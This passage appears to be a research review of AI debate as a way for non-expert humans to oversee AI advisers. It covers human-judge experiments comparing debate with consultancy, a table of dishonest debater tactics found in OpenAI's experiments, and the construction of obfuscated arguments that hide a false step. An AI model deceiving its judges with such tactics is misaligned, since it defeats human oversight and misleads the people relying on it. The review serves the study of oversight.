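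In the third experiment in the 2026 paper, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that participants on each side gave higher ratings to the version that ended with their own view, which differences in the evidence can hardly explain. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 840 British adults in which people for and against immigration likewise rated identical arguments differently. A judge's beliefs can reasonably have some influence on these ratings, provided the judge does not count the same belief again in the verdict.

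It is less clear whether belief affects how well people distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In 2024, Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that it did. But *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, an earlier report on the task by Deans-Browne and Singmann, gave different results from two analyses of the same data. When they treated the ratings as continuous, they found no such effect. When they reduced the ratings to "good" or "bad" and used signal detection theory, they found that people discriminated better the more strongly they believed the claim. Researchers once reported the opposite pattern for syllogisms, and this result may likewise depend on the method of analysis.

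Deans-Browne and colleagues were surprised that inconsistent arguments beat appeals to authority. But the statements within each inconsistent argument could all be true together, so the arguments were not strict contradictions. For example, abortion might protect women's health and also encourage a careless attitude to life. That argument is flawed because it never explains why the reasons in favour outweigh the reason against, but it still gives two substantial reasons for its conclusion, which may well be better than none. A debate judge who marked down every concession would discourage honest debaters from admitting the weak points in their case.

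### Filling the gaps for one side

Readers might rate an argument higher when they agree with it because they fill its gaps from their own knowledge. A judge who already suspects Mara may think of other ways she could have heard about the sale and give the accuser credit for them. In the deductivist's terms, the judge supplies missing premises for only one debater.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested a version of this idea. After rating the arguments, participants took a surprise memory test with ten statements for each argument, some they had read and some new. If a congenial argument brings related knowledge to mind, people should be better at recognising the congenial statements they had read, but also more likely to think they had read new ones. Belief did not consistently have this effect. The researchers suggest that people may rely on their beliefs to help them remember only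 when the memory task is hard. The experiment does not rule the idea out, because readers could still fill gaps while rating an argument without later confusing their additions with the text.

### Do people object to the premises or the link?

A judge can criticise an argument by disputing a premise, the conclusion or the link between them. In *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning*, Shaw (1996) studied which of these people choose when they read newspaper and magazine editorials. In the first of two experiments, people were more likely to object that a premise or conclusion was false than that the premises gave the conclusion little support. In the second, they were also better and faster at challenging the truth of a premise or conclusion than at challenging the link.

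An objection to a premise can defeat an argument, so it is more useful to a judge than an objection to the conclusion, which only restates the disagreement. For example, if the judge says that Mara would never lie, neither debater learns what is wrong with the accuser's reasons.

The preference for attacking premises helps when the dishonest debater relies on false premises and the judge has evidence against them, but it is a weakness when all the statements are true. A debater could quote the agent's visit, Mara's visit and her wish to own the house word for word, then draw a conclusion that they hardly support. A judge who mainly checks whether statements are true would find nothing to object to. Guaranteed quotations might even make this worse, because they settle whether the statements are true, which is what judges check most readily.

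However, people can find weak links between premises and conclusion when something draws their attention to the link. Shaw's participants raised more objections to it after rating how well the premises supported the conclusion. Rating how believable the premises and conclusion were also helped, which is less expected because that task seems to direct attention to truth. Both tasks possibly helped because they make people treat the premises and conclusion as separate statements. In the second experiment, participants who identified the premises and conclusion produced better objections to the link.

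The deductivist's point makes objections harder to count, because one objection can target both a link and an unstated premise. "People often visit a house without hearing the family's news" objects to the accuser's link, but it also contradicts the unstated premise that visitors hear such news. Participants may therefore notice more weak links than the count shows, because they express some of them as false premises.

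### When somebody's word is evidence

A judge who knows less than the debaters will have to rely on somebody's word, even though textbooks often list the appeal to authority as a fallacy. The low ratings for such appeals therefore do not mean that judges should ignore experts and witnesses. The value of a source's statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the source would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

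Suppose a solicitor in the story says that nobody told Mara about the sale until Wednesday. The judge starts by assigning a 30% probability that she knew before Tuesday. If the solicitor would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the probability that she knew falls to about 4.5%. If the solicitor is protecting Mara and would say it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 30%, even if the solicitor knows the family's affairs well.

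People seem to consider the source, to some degree, when they judge an appeal to authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe work by Harris and others (2016), who found that people's ratings of such appeals depend on the source's expertise and trustworthiness, as a Bayesian account predicts. In the political experiments, the sources were politicians, celebrities and organisations, often giving views on moral questions. Low ratings for their endorsements may be reasonable, and do not show how people would judge a chemist's statement about a chemical.

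Debate adds two complications. When researchers assign the answers, each debater would defend its answer whether or not it was true, so its confidence is no evidence that the answer is true. Debaters also choose whom to quote. If 95 of 100 specialists reject an answer, the debater defending it will quote one of the other five. Even if the quotation is accurate and the specialist sincere, the judge needs to know about the 95, and the opposing debater can mention them.

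Deans-Browne and colleagues leave open whether people with different beliefs agree about which sources deserve trust. If people disagree about this, judges may reject an expert's testimony because it contradicts what they already think. Expert testimony would then be less useful to an honest debater whose answer is surprising, which is when the judge most needs it.

### Questions on which the judge has no strong view

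Many questions intended for AI debate are unlike political controversies. A judge may have no opinion on whether a piece of code has a security flaw, or on whether Mara lied in a story the judge has never read. The figures in the table suggest that belief would give neither side much advantage in such cases. Several of the political claims also have no agreed right answer, so the experiments cannot measure how often belief led people to a wrong answer.

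Having no opinion does not necessarily make someone a good judge, though, as the neutral students in Wolfe and Kurby's experiment were no better than the others at recognising relevant reasons. Familiarity with a type of argument may matter more. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues cite a comparison in which first-year psychology students did worse than psychological scientists at judging the plausibility of informal arguments and detecting fallacies. The questions required no specialist knowledge. But The Psychologist points out that the arguments were at least partly related to the scientists' field, so their advantage might not extend to other subjects.

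Belief bias also occurs outside politics. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* reviews studies by Koehler in which scientists judged the quality of research. They were more likely to assume a study was done properly when its results agreed with their beliefs, and more sceptical when its results did not. An expert judge in a factual debate may therefore have both better skills and stronger expectations.

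Debaters can also give the judge an opinion. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by language models raised the average rating when they supported an answer and lowered it when they opposed it, even though most people know a good deal about such questions. A judge who starts a debate without a view may therefore have one after the opening speech. Wolfe and Kurby's students stated their beliefs in a separate survey before the experiment, so their results cannot show whether an opinion formed minutes earlier would bias a judge's assessment of the opponent's reply.

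## One AI adviser or two: the experiments with human judges

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged arguments that no opponent had answered. Since 2022, several research groups have tested debates directly, using questions whose answers they knew. The early debates did not help human judges. Later ones did better, and in four studies judges were right about nine or ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. It is harder to tell why they were right, because that depends on what they could check for themselves.

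### Short debates about a story the judge could search

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the passages and argue for assigned answers. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, each up to 500 characters long with one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

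The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole passage. Sometimes they saw only the passage, sometimes the quotations as well, and sometimes both the quotations and the arguments. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy was 63–70% with the passage alone and 72–74% with quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, and accuracy was 68–72%.

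One possible reason is that the writers worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. Also, 21 of the 91 judges who completed a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Those who mistrusted the arguments were as accurate as the others.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%. With only the passage and quotations, the figures were 74.8% and 17.5%. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless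 they were at least 75% sure. About 13% of answers were then wrong, with or without arguments. Having the arguments made no significant difference in any of these comparisons.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that was carrying off some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and it accurately quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. That remark is weak evidence for bounty hunters, since plenty of other kidnappers would also want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quoted the ship saying that its masters only wished to question and examine the passengers.

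A judge can see that the step is weak without reading the story, but has to search the story to confirm that it contains no bounty hunters. These judges could search the story, and they were already right about three-quarters of the time without the debate, which may be why it helped them so little. Poor arguments are a less likely explanation. Two people rated the quality of a sample of the arguments and gave an average score above 7 out of 10, with higher scores for the arguments for right answers than for those for wrong ones.

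Neither experiment varied whether the dishonest argument had a false premise or a weak reasoning step, and the researchers did not sort the judges' errors by type. The accuracy results therefore cannot show which kind of flaw the judges missed.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, so the debaters had information the judge lacked, as in the example about Mara. Nineteen people at New York University took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 students from the university's debating team. Most readers got each question wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the story, but all readers got it right without a time limit. The judges could almost never guess the answer before the debate. In 91% of debates, they began between 45% and 55% sure of each of the two possible answers.

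Judges decided when to stop, and the researchers scored them by the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gave the right answer 90% would lose about 0.15 points, one who gave it 50% would lose 1 point, and one who gave it 10% would lose 3.3. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe, and by continuing only while another round seems worth its cost.

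Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). If the sessions are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points. The conditions also differed in other ways, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. The result held up when they partially controlled for these differences.

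Most of the judges' mistakes in consultancies came from dishonest consultants, who deceived the judge 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged 4.0.

Adding an opponent made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy when GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant. It was also a poor opponent, since about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Debate may therefore help judges more than consultancy only when a lone adviser is good at deceiving people and an opponent is good at exposing the deception.

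Michael and colleagues then examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The table gives the main problems, and a session could have more than one.

| Problem | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |
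| The honest side did not present important evidence when it was needed | 11 | 5 |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge's | 7 | 6 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| The honest side did not respond to its opponent | 5 | 0 |
| The judge misread the question | 4 | 1 |
| The right answer depended on large inferences beyond the text | 1 | 2 |

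These categories describe what went wrong in the session, not whether the judge accepted a false premise or a bad inference. A "clear argument" the judge missed could have been a quotation refuting a premise or an explanation of why a conclusion did not follow. An appeal to false intuition could make a premise seem true or a weak inference seem sound. The most common problem in both columns was that evidence did not reach the judge. Better reasoning would not have helped a judge who never saw the decisive passage, unless it led the judge to ask for it.

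Some of the other errors have a simple remedy. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after the first round or immediately after changing sides, so the opponent had no chance to reply. Requiring one more round in these cases would give the honest debater that chance.

### What a verified quotation settles

Suppose Mara's accuser claims that her cousin telephoned her about the sale on Monday. A judge who can't read the story can only ask how plausible this is. Verified quotations make part of the dispute checkable, because the software confirms whether the quoted words are in the story.

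In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program checked every quotation against the story. It marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. They limit their conclusions to debates with this kind of evidence. Without verified quotations, they point out, a dishonest debater could invent another story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. In their test with a language model as the judge, accuracy fell without quotations.

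But a match shows only that the words appear in the text. The accuser might quote the cousin as saying, "I told Mara everything on Monday", and omit the next words, "about the wedding". The quotation is genuine, but it seems to support a false premise, that Mara heard about the sale on Monday. The cousin could also be lying, or the scene could be a dream. An opposing debater can quote the missing words, but a consultant defending the accusation would have a strong incentive to leave them out.

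A claim that something is absent is harder to verify. No quotation can show that a story never mentions bounty hunters, so the judge has to rely on the other debater's failure to quote a passage that does.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy even though judges saw less of the story, so the amount of quoted text does not explain the difference. Consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new material per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. By the end, judges had seen about 5.8% of the story in a consultancy and 3.5% in a debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote more because nobody has tested their claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent cannot refute it.

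Science-fiction stories are an easy case for this kind of checking because all the evidence is in one short text. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates in other fields to need their own kinds of checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They leave open how well the method would work when the evidence is spread across a large literature or when a model's knowledge cannot be cited.

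### AI debaters who argue well enough

Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of its argument for each turn and having another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per debater in each. Consultants had 300 words per round, so judges saw similar amounts of argument either way.

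The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a trial period. They based the selection on how much judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, to avoid using the right answers. In the final phase, these judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancies and 88% after debates. The result after debates was close to the 89% scored in an earlier study by people who had read the stories, though that study's questions were somewhat less strictly filtered.

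Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Judges in debates were no more accurate when they could ask questions. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge direct the debaters to unclear points. The opposing debater may already have been raising the points that judges would have asked about.

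The result is strong for this set of questions, but the 953 judgements covered only 47 questions. The judges were also a selected group with several weeks of practice, so people new to the task might do worse. Khan and colleagues add that developers had already trained these models towards honesty, and that debate might not work as well with models inclined to deceive.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for every wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly. In consultancies, judges most often failed to get key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. As Michael and colleagues also found, the errors concerned evidence more than logic. But Khan and colleagues did not vary false premises and invalid steps separately or count judges' errors of each kind, so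 the 12% of wrong answers after debates could include both.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who already had beliefs about the subject, which people don't have about a story they have never heard of. They chose claims about COVID-19 and selected 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and cited sources that the researchers supplied. In both debate and consultancy, judges could ask questions over three rounds, and they gave an answer before and after the rounds.

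The table gives the percentage of right answers in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Both groups became about 7 points more accurate during debates. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points, compared with 4.7 among sceptics) because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

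The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Among sceptics, debate's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 14 points. The interval for mainstream judges is about 6 to 24 points. A direct test of whether debate's effect depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant either (p = 0.13).

Mainstream judges lost accuracy in consultancies when consultants talked them out of right answers. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge began with the right answer and met a consultant who defended the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in 39.5% of them, compared with 60.9% of the 64 such sessions with sceptics. When the consultant was right and the judge began wrong, both groups usually changed their minds (77.5% and 72.1%). Mainstream judges were therefore about as open to correction as sceptics, but easier to mislead. Debate reduced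 this danger. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancies.

A person's general view of COVID-19 poorly predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges. One of the paper's examples is the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. A strong believer in masks might reject this claim because it sounds like an attack on masks. The experiment therefore tests judges who have opinions about the subject, but those opinions don't always favour the wrong answer.

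The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers human judgements of claims about climate change. It puts debate's lead over consultancy at 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

Rahman and colleagues did not separate false premises from faulty reasoning in the materials or in the judges' errors. Rejecting the true claim about masks would count as the same wrong answer whether the judge disbelieved a cited study or accepted the study but thought it did not support the claim.

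### Debates with no hidden text

Giving debaters a text that the judge can't read is a convenient way to make them better informed. But an advanced AI system may have an advantage because it has broader knowledge or reasons better, and it may have no text to quote. Carro and colleagues tested something closer to this situation. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5 and relied on what the model already knew, and there was no tool to verify quotations.

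The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, 3D bioprinting and exascale computers. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. They used reliable sources but did not have specialists check the statements. They recruited judges online and asked them not to look anything up. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words.

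One pair of statements was about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, holding back an existing market. The false one was that the government supported research into them but gave up because they were not viable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. This reply is close to valid but has a false premise. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject it, but otherwise has to choose between two confident assertions.

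The honest debater's argument was also flawed. The debater claimed that a 1973 ban had restricted a functioning market, but by the debater's own dates Concorde did not enter service until three years later. A judge who picked the true statement may have spotted the opponent's false premise, missed this flaw, or both.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate on the question they had been asked beforehand, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 who took part in a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their confidence rose.

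With debate, 53 of the 92 final answers were right (58%), which is not far above guessing. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%. Judges improved significantly from a poor start, but their final accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

The low start could also have exaggerated the improvement. With 54 people wrong at first and only 38 right, even random changes of mind would have corrected more answers than they spoiled. But the changes were not random, since about 35% of those who began wrong switched to the right answer (19 of 54), while only 11% of those who began right switched to the wrong one (4 of 38). In consultancies, the figures were 41% (16 of 39) and 44% (18 of 41). Consultants changed more minds than debaters did, but the people they advised were no more likely to switch if they began wrong than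 if they began right.

Carro and colleagues had also asked people about the technology in general, for example whether anybody had developed supersonic aircraft. Among the 45 debate judges with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below chance. Among the other 47, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

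In a separate transfer test, the researchers checked whether people would apply what they had learned to a different question. They had required debaters to keep to a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft did or did not exist. Someone who learned from the debate about the ban that such aircraft existed should find it easier to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Of 89 people who answered a second question like this, 58.4% were right, with a 95% interval of 49% to 67%.

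Carro and colleagues infer from the similarity of 58.4% and 57.6% that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so the two may differ considerably, and neither figure is clearly better than guessing. The test doesn't show whether debate corrected a general belief that people then used as a premise elsewhere.

### What an opponent adds

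The table shows the debate results side by side. Debate's lead over consultancy is similar in all four studies that compared them, but the judges' accuracy differs between studies. The intervals are rough because their calculation assumes that all sessions are independent. The table gives no interval for Khan and colleagues because calculating one would require the number of judgements per procedure.

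| Study | What judges could check | Before or without debate | After consultancy | After debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for up to five minutes | 75% | – | 72% | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 10 points (0 to 21) |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
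| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | Cited sources | 63% | 60% | 70% | 10 points (4 to 16) |
| Carro and colleagues | Only the arguments | 41% | 49% | 58% | 9 points (−6 to 24) |

Judges with verified quotations were the most accurate, as expected if debate works best when judges can check premises. But the studies also differed in their questions, judges and debaters, so the comparison does not show that the quotations caused the higher accuracy.

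An opponent can help the judge spot a false premise by supplying evidence the judge lacks, as when Mara's defender quotes the letter that reached her on Wednesday. This works only if the judge can tell whether the evidence is genuine.

When an argument contains a bad inference, such as the step from unharmed captives to bounty hunters, the opponent mainly points out a flaw that the judge could have found alone. This helps, because Shaw's readers raised more objections to such steps when a task made them examine each one. But a dishonest opponent can object to a valid step just as easily. The judge then has to work out whether the step is valid, and people in the syllogism experiments did this only modestly better than chance.

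The debate results mainly concern how judges handle premises and missing evidence. The designs with hidden stories gave debaters an advantage in information, not in logic, and the error analyses mostly describe evidence the judge never saw. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasive strategies in their transcripts. Both models detected conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, but found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7–8%. This suggests that these judges seldom had to settle a dispute about whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

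None of the six studies compared debates in which the dishonest side relied on a false premise with otherwise similar debates in which it relied on a bad inference. Without that comparison, judges with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in how well they handle each kind of error. Suppose dishonest debaters use a false premise in 80% of debates and a bad inference in the other 20%. A judge who is right in 95% of the debates with false premises and 40% of those with bad inferences will be right 84% of the time overall. A judge who is right in 84% of each kind will have the same overall accuracy. If training then teaches the debaters to use bad inferences in 80% of debates, the first judge's accuracy will fall to 51%, while the second's will stay at 84%.

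## Splitting an argument so that each part can be judged

An organiser can test whether a judge handles false premises or bad inferences better by having the judge rule on a single premise or inference. Recursive debate ends in such a ruling. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the debate continues on that sub-claim alone. This repeats until the judge is left with a statement small enough to check. The debate about counting primes followed this pattern.

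The judge can then settle an argument much longer than they could read. If each claim has three sub-claims and the debaters go down six levels, the full argument ends in 729 statements, but the judge checks only one. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who had tested debate at OpenAI, described one debater as having the whole tree of claims in mind while the other looks for a branch with a flaw. If that search ends at a true statement, the judge has reason to trust the other 728 as well, but only if the opponent would have found any flaw that existed.

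### Premises and inferences as separate disputes

In a recursive debate, the accusation against Mara becomes three sub-claims:

- Anyone who knew of the sale before Tuesday lied.
- Mara knew before Tuesday.
- If both of these are true, then Mara lied.

The defender has read the story and disputes only that Mara knew. The accuser then has to support that sub-claim, perhaps by saying that a cousin called Mara on Monday, that the cousin told her "everything", and that this included the sale. The defender disputes the last point and quotes the rest of the cousin's sentence, "about the wedding". The judge can now ignore Mara's character and compare one statement with one verified quotation.

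If the accuser had instead argued that anyone who lied knew of the sale, the defender would accept both premises and dispute the inference. The judge could settle that dispute without any quotation. An organiser who records which sub-claim reached the judge can therefore count premise errors and inference errors separately.

Reasoning and premises are harder to separate in everyday arguments. If the accuser infers that Mara knew from her visiting the house on the same day as an estate agent, the debaters would have to break that inference into further factual claims, such as that the two were there at the same time.

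Letting one sub-claim decide the whole debate also has a drawback. An accuser who is right that Mara lied will lose if they make a careless mistake about when she heard of the sale. Training should teach debaters to choose sub-claims they can defend, but until it does, the verdict will depend partly on how careful they are.

### The OpenAI experiments

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI tried out debate in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. The debaters understood physics well and the judges did not. Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time in at most ten minutes.

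At first, the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and online workers, who tended to rush, judged the transcripts. The team then brought in better judges and let them question the debaters, but debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

After that, the team stopped comparing accuracy with baselines. It looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and tried again. The experiments therefore produced a list of successful tactics instead of an accuracy rate. Barnes and Christiano extended the list in *Debate update* in December 2020.

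| Dishonest tactic | How it works | Rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The debater pretends not to understand a question, or answers with another question | Debaters make short claims and objections, and the debate continues on one objection |
| Misleading implication | Every claim is true, but together they suggest a wrong answer | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
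| Ambiguity | A phrase changes its meaning depending on what the opponent disputes | Cross-examination |
| Looping | The debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never reaches a statement the judge can check | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Overconfidence | The debater claims to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes |

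The rule against misleading implications lets the opponent dispute an inference. Without it, an honest debater facing true statements with a misleading implication had to attack one of the statements. The scoring rule matters because, when 98% is the honest estimate, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under the scoring rule, the overconfident debater gains slightly in those 98 cases and loses heavily in the other two, so the honest estimate does better on average.

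In the 2019 rules, each debater supported its answer with two to four claims, totalling at most 250 characters, and then objected to the opponent's claims. Whoever won the final round won the debate. Judges had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. This assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argued that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy when judges make it, debaters do best by being honest.

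The later experiments also screened judges. Barnes and Christiano accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could reason carefully but still needed the debaters' help.

### Cross-examination

Breaking an argument into short pieces made ambiguity worse, because each piece lost its context. In one debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The premise is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, while the overflow follows only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could choose the first meaning when the opponent disputed the premise and the second when the opponent disputed the inference, so a judge who saw only one of these disputes would find nothing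 wrong.

Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the debater made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent will dispute. If it says it meant only the ice, the opponent disputes the inference, and if it says it meant the ice and the air, the opponent disputes the premise. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

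Saving a copy is easy with an AI system but impossible with a person, so the team proposed substituting a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice. In theory, it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose answers have exponentially long proofs. That result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

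### Arguments with an error nobody can find

The next problem arose in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, and it did not depend on evasion or ambiguity. Barnes, who played both sides, knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued that one jet would reach further, citing Bernoulli's principle that faster-flowing water has lower pressure. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

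This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

Barnes and Christiano use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose the debaters are discussing a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless says that it is prime. This debater divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into two parts, chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be in either, and claims that there is no factor in the lower part and none in the upper part. The debater then divides each part again in the same way.

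After ten rounds, the argument consists of 1,024 statements of the form "this range contains no factor." Exactly one is false, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. The honest debater has to guess which half to dispute in every round, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right all ten times. Otherwise the debate ends at a true statement. The judge checks it, finds it true, and rules for the dishonest debater.

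A judge who perfectly separates validity from truth will make the same ruling. The argument is valid because a number with no factor in any of the ranges must be prime, and the judge is right to be 99.9% sure of each premise. By Adams's bound, 1,024 doubts of about 0.1% add up to 100%, so the judge's confidence in the premises doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is at all likely. But the judge would have to reach the same verdict on a sound argument with 1,024 steps if they were 99.9% sure of each.

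Checking one statement barely helps a judge tell the two arguments apart. A sound argument always passes the check, and the obfuscated one passes 1,023 times out of 1,024. A judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should be 50.02% confident after the statement passes.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one therefore means little. Their physics arguments had no similar weakness for an honest debater to point out. To construct such an argument, a debater picks a related statement that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and is about 50% likely otherwise. The debater claims that the statement is true and that it implies the wrong answer, then defends both claims in the same way. Barnes and Christiano believed they could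 do this for every physics question they had studied.

Honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 statements before it was half finished. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to favour the honest debater. However, this evidence comes from one team and a small set of questions, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust such an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short enough for those checks to work or robust enough that only many errors would overturn it.

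### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to forbid large, unexplained sub-claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have one debater write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The dishonest debater can no longer claim that a vast range contains no factor, because it would have to list every candidate.

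The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small changes in people's answers cannot add up to a large change in the result.

In one example, a debater reviews whether caffeine helps students learn. It lists every study it found and explains why it included or excluded each one. For one excluded study, it predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the method. If the opponent disputes this, the organiser asks human raters, and the debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

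"Close enough" can be very strict. The rules use a number *K* to describe how strongly changes in human answers can affect the result. At *K* = 1, the prediction has to be within about a sixth of a percentage point, and the published formula gives roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so this figure is not a forecast of how many answers would be needed in practice. But it shows that the number can be impractically large even though it doesn't grow as arguments get longer.

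The bigger restriction is that somebody must be able to write out the full argument. An experienced physicist may know an answer from having solved hundreds of similar problems, but be unable to write a manageable proof that a layperson could check line by line.

### Making the author of the argument find the error

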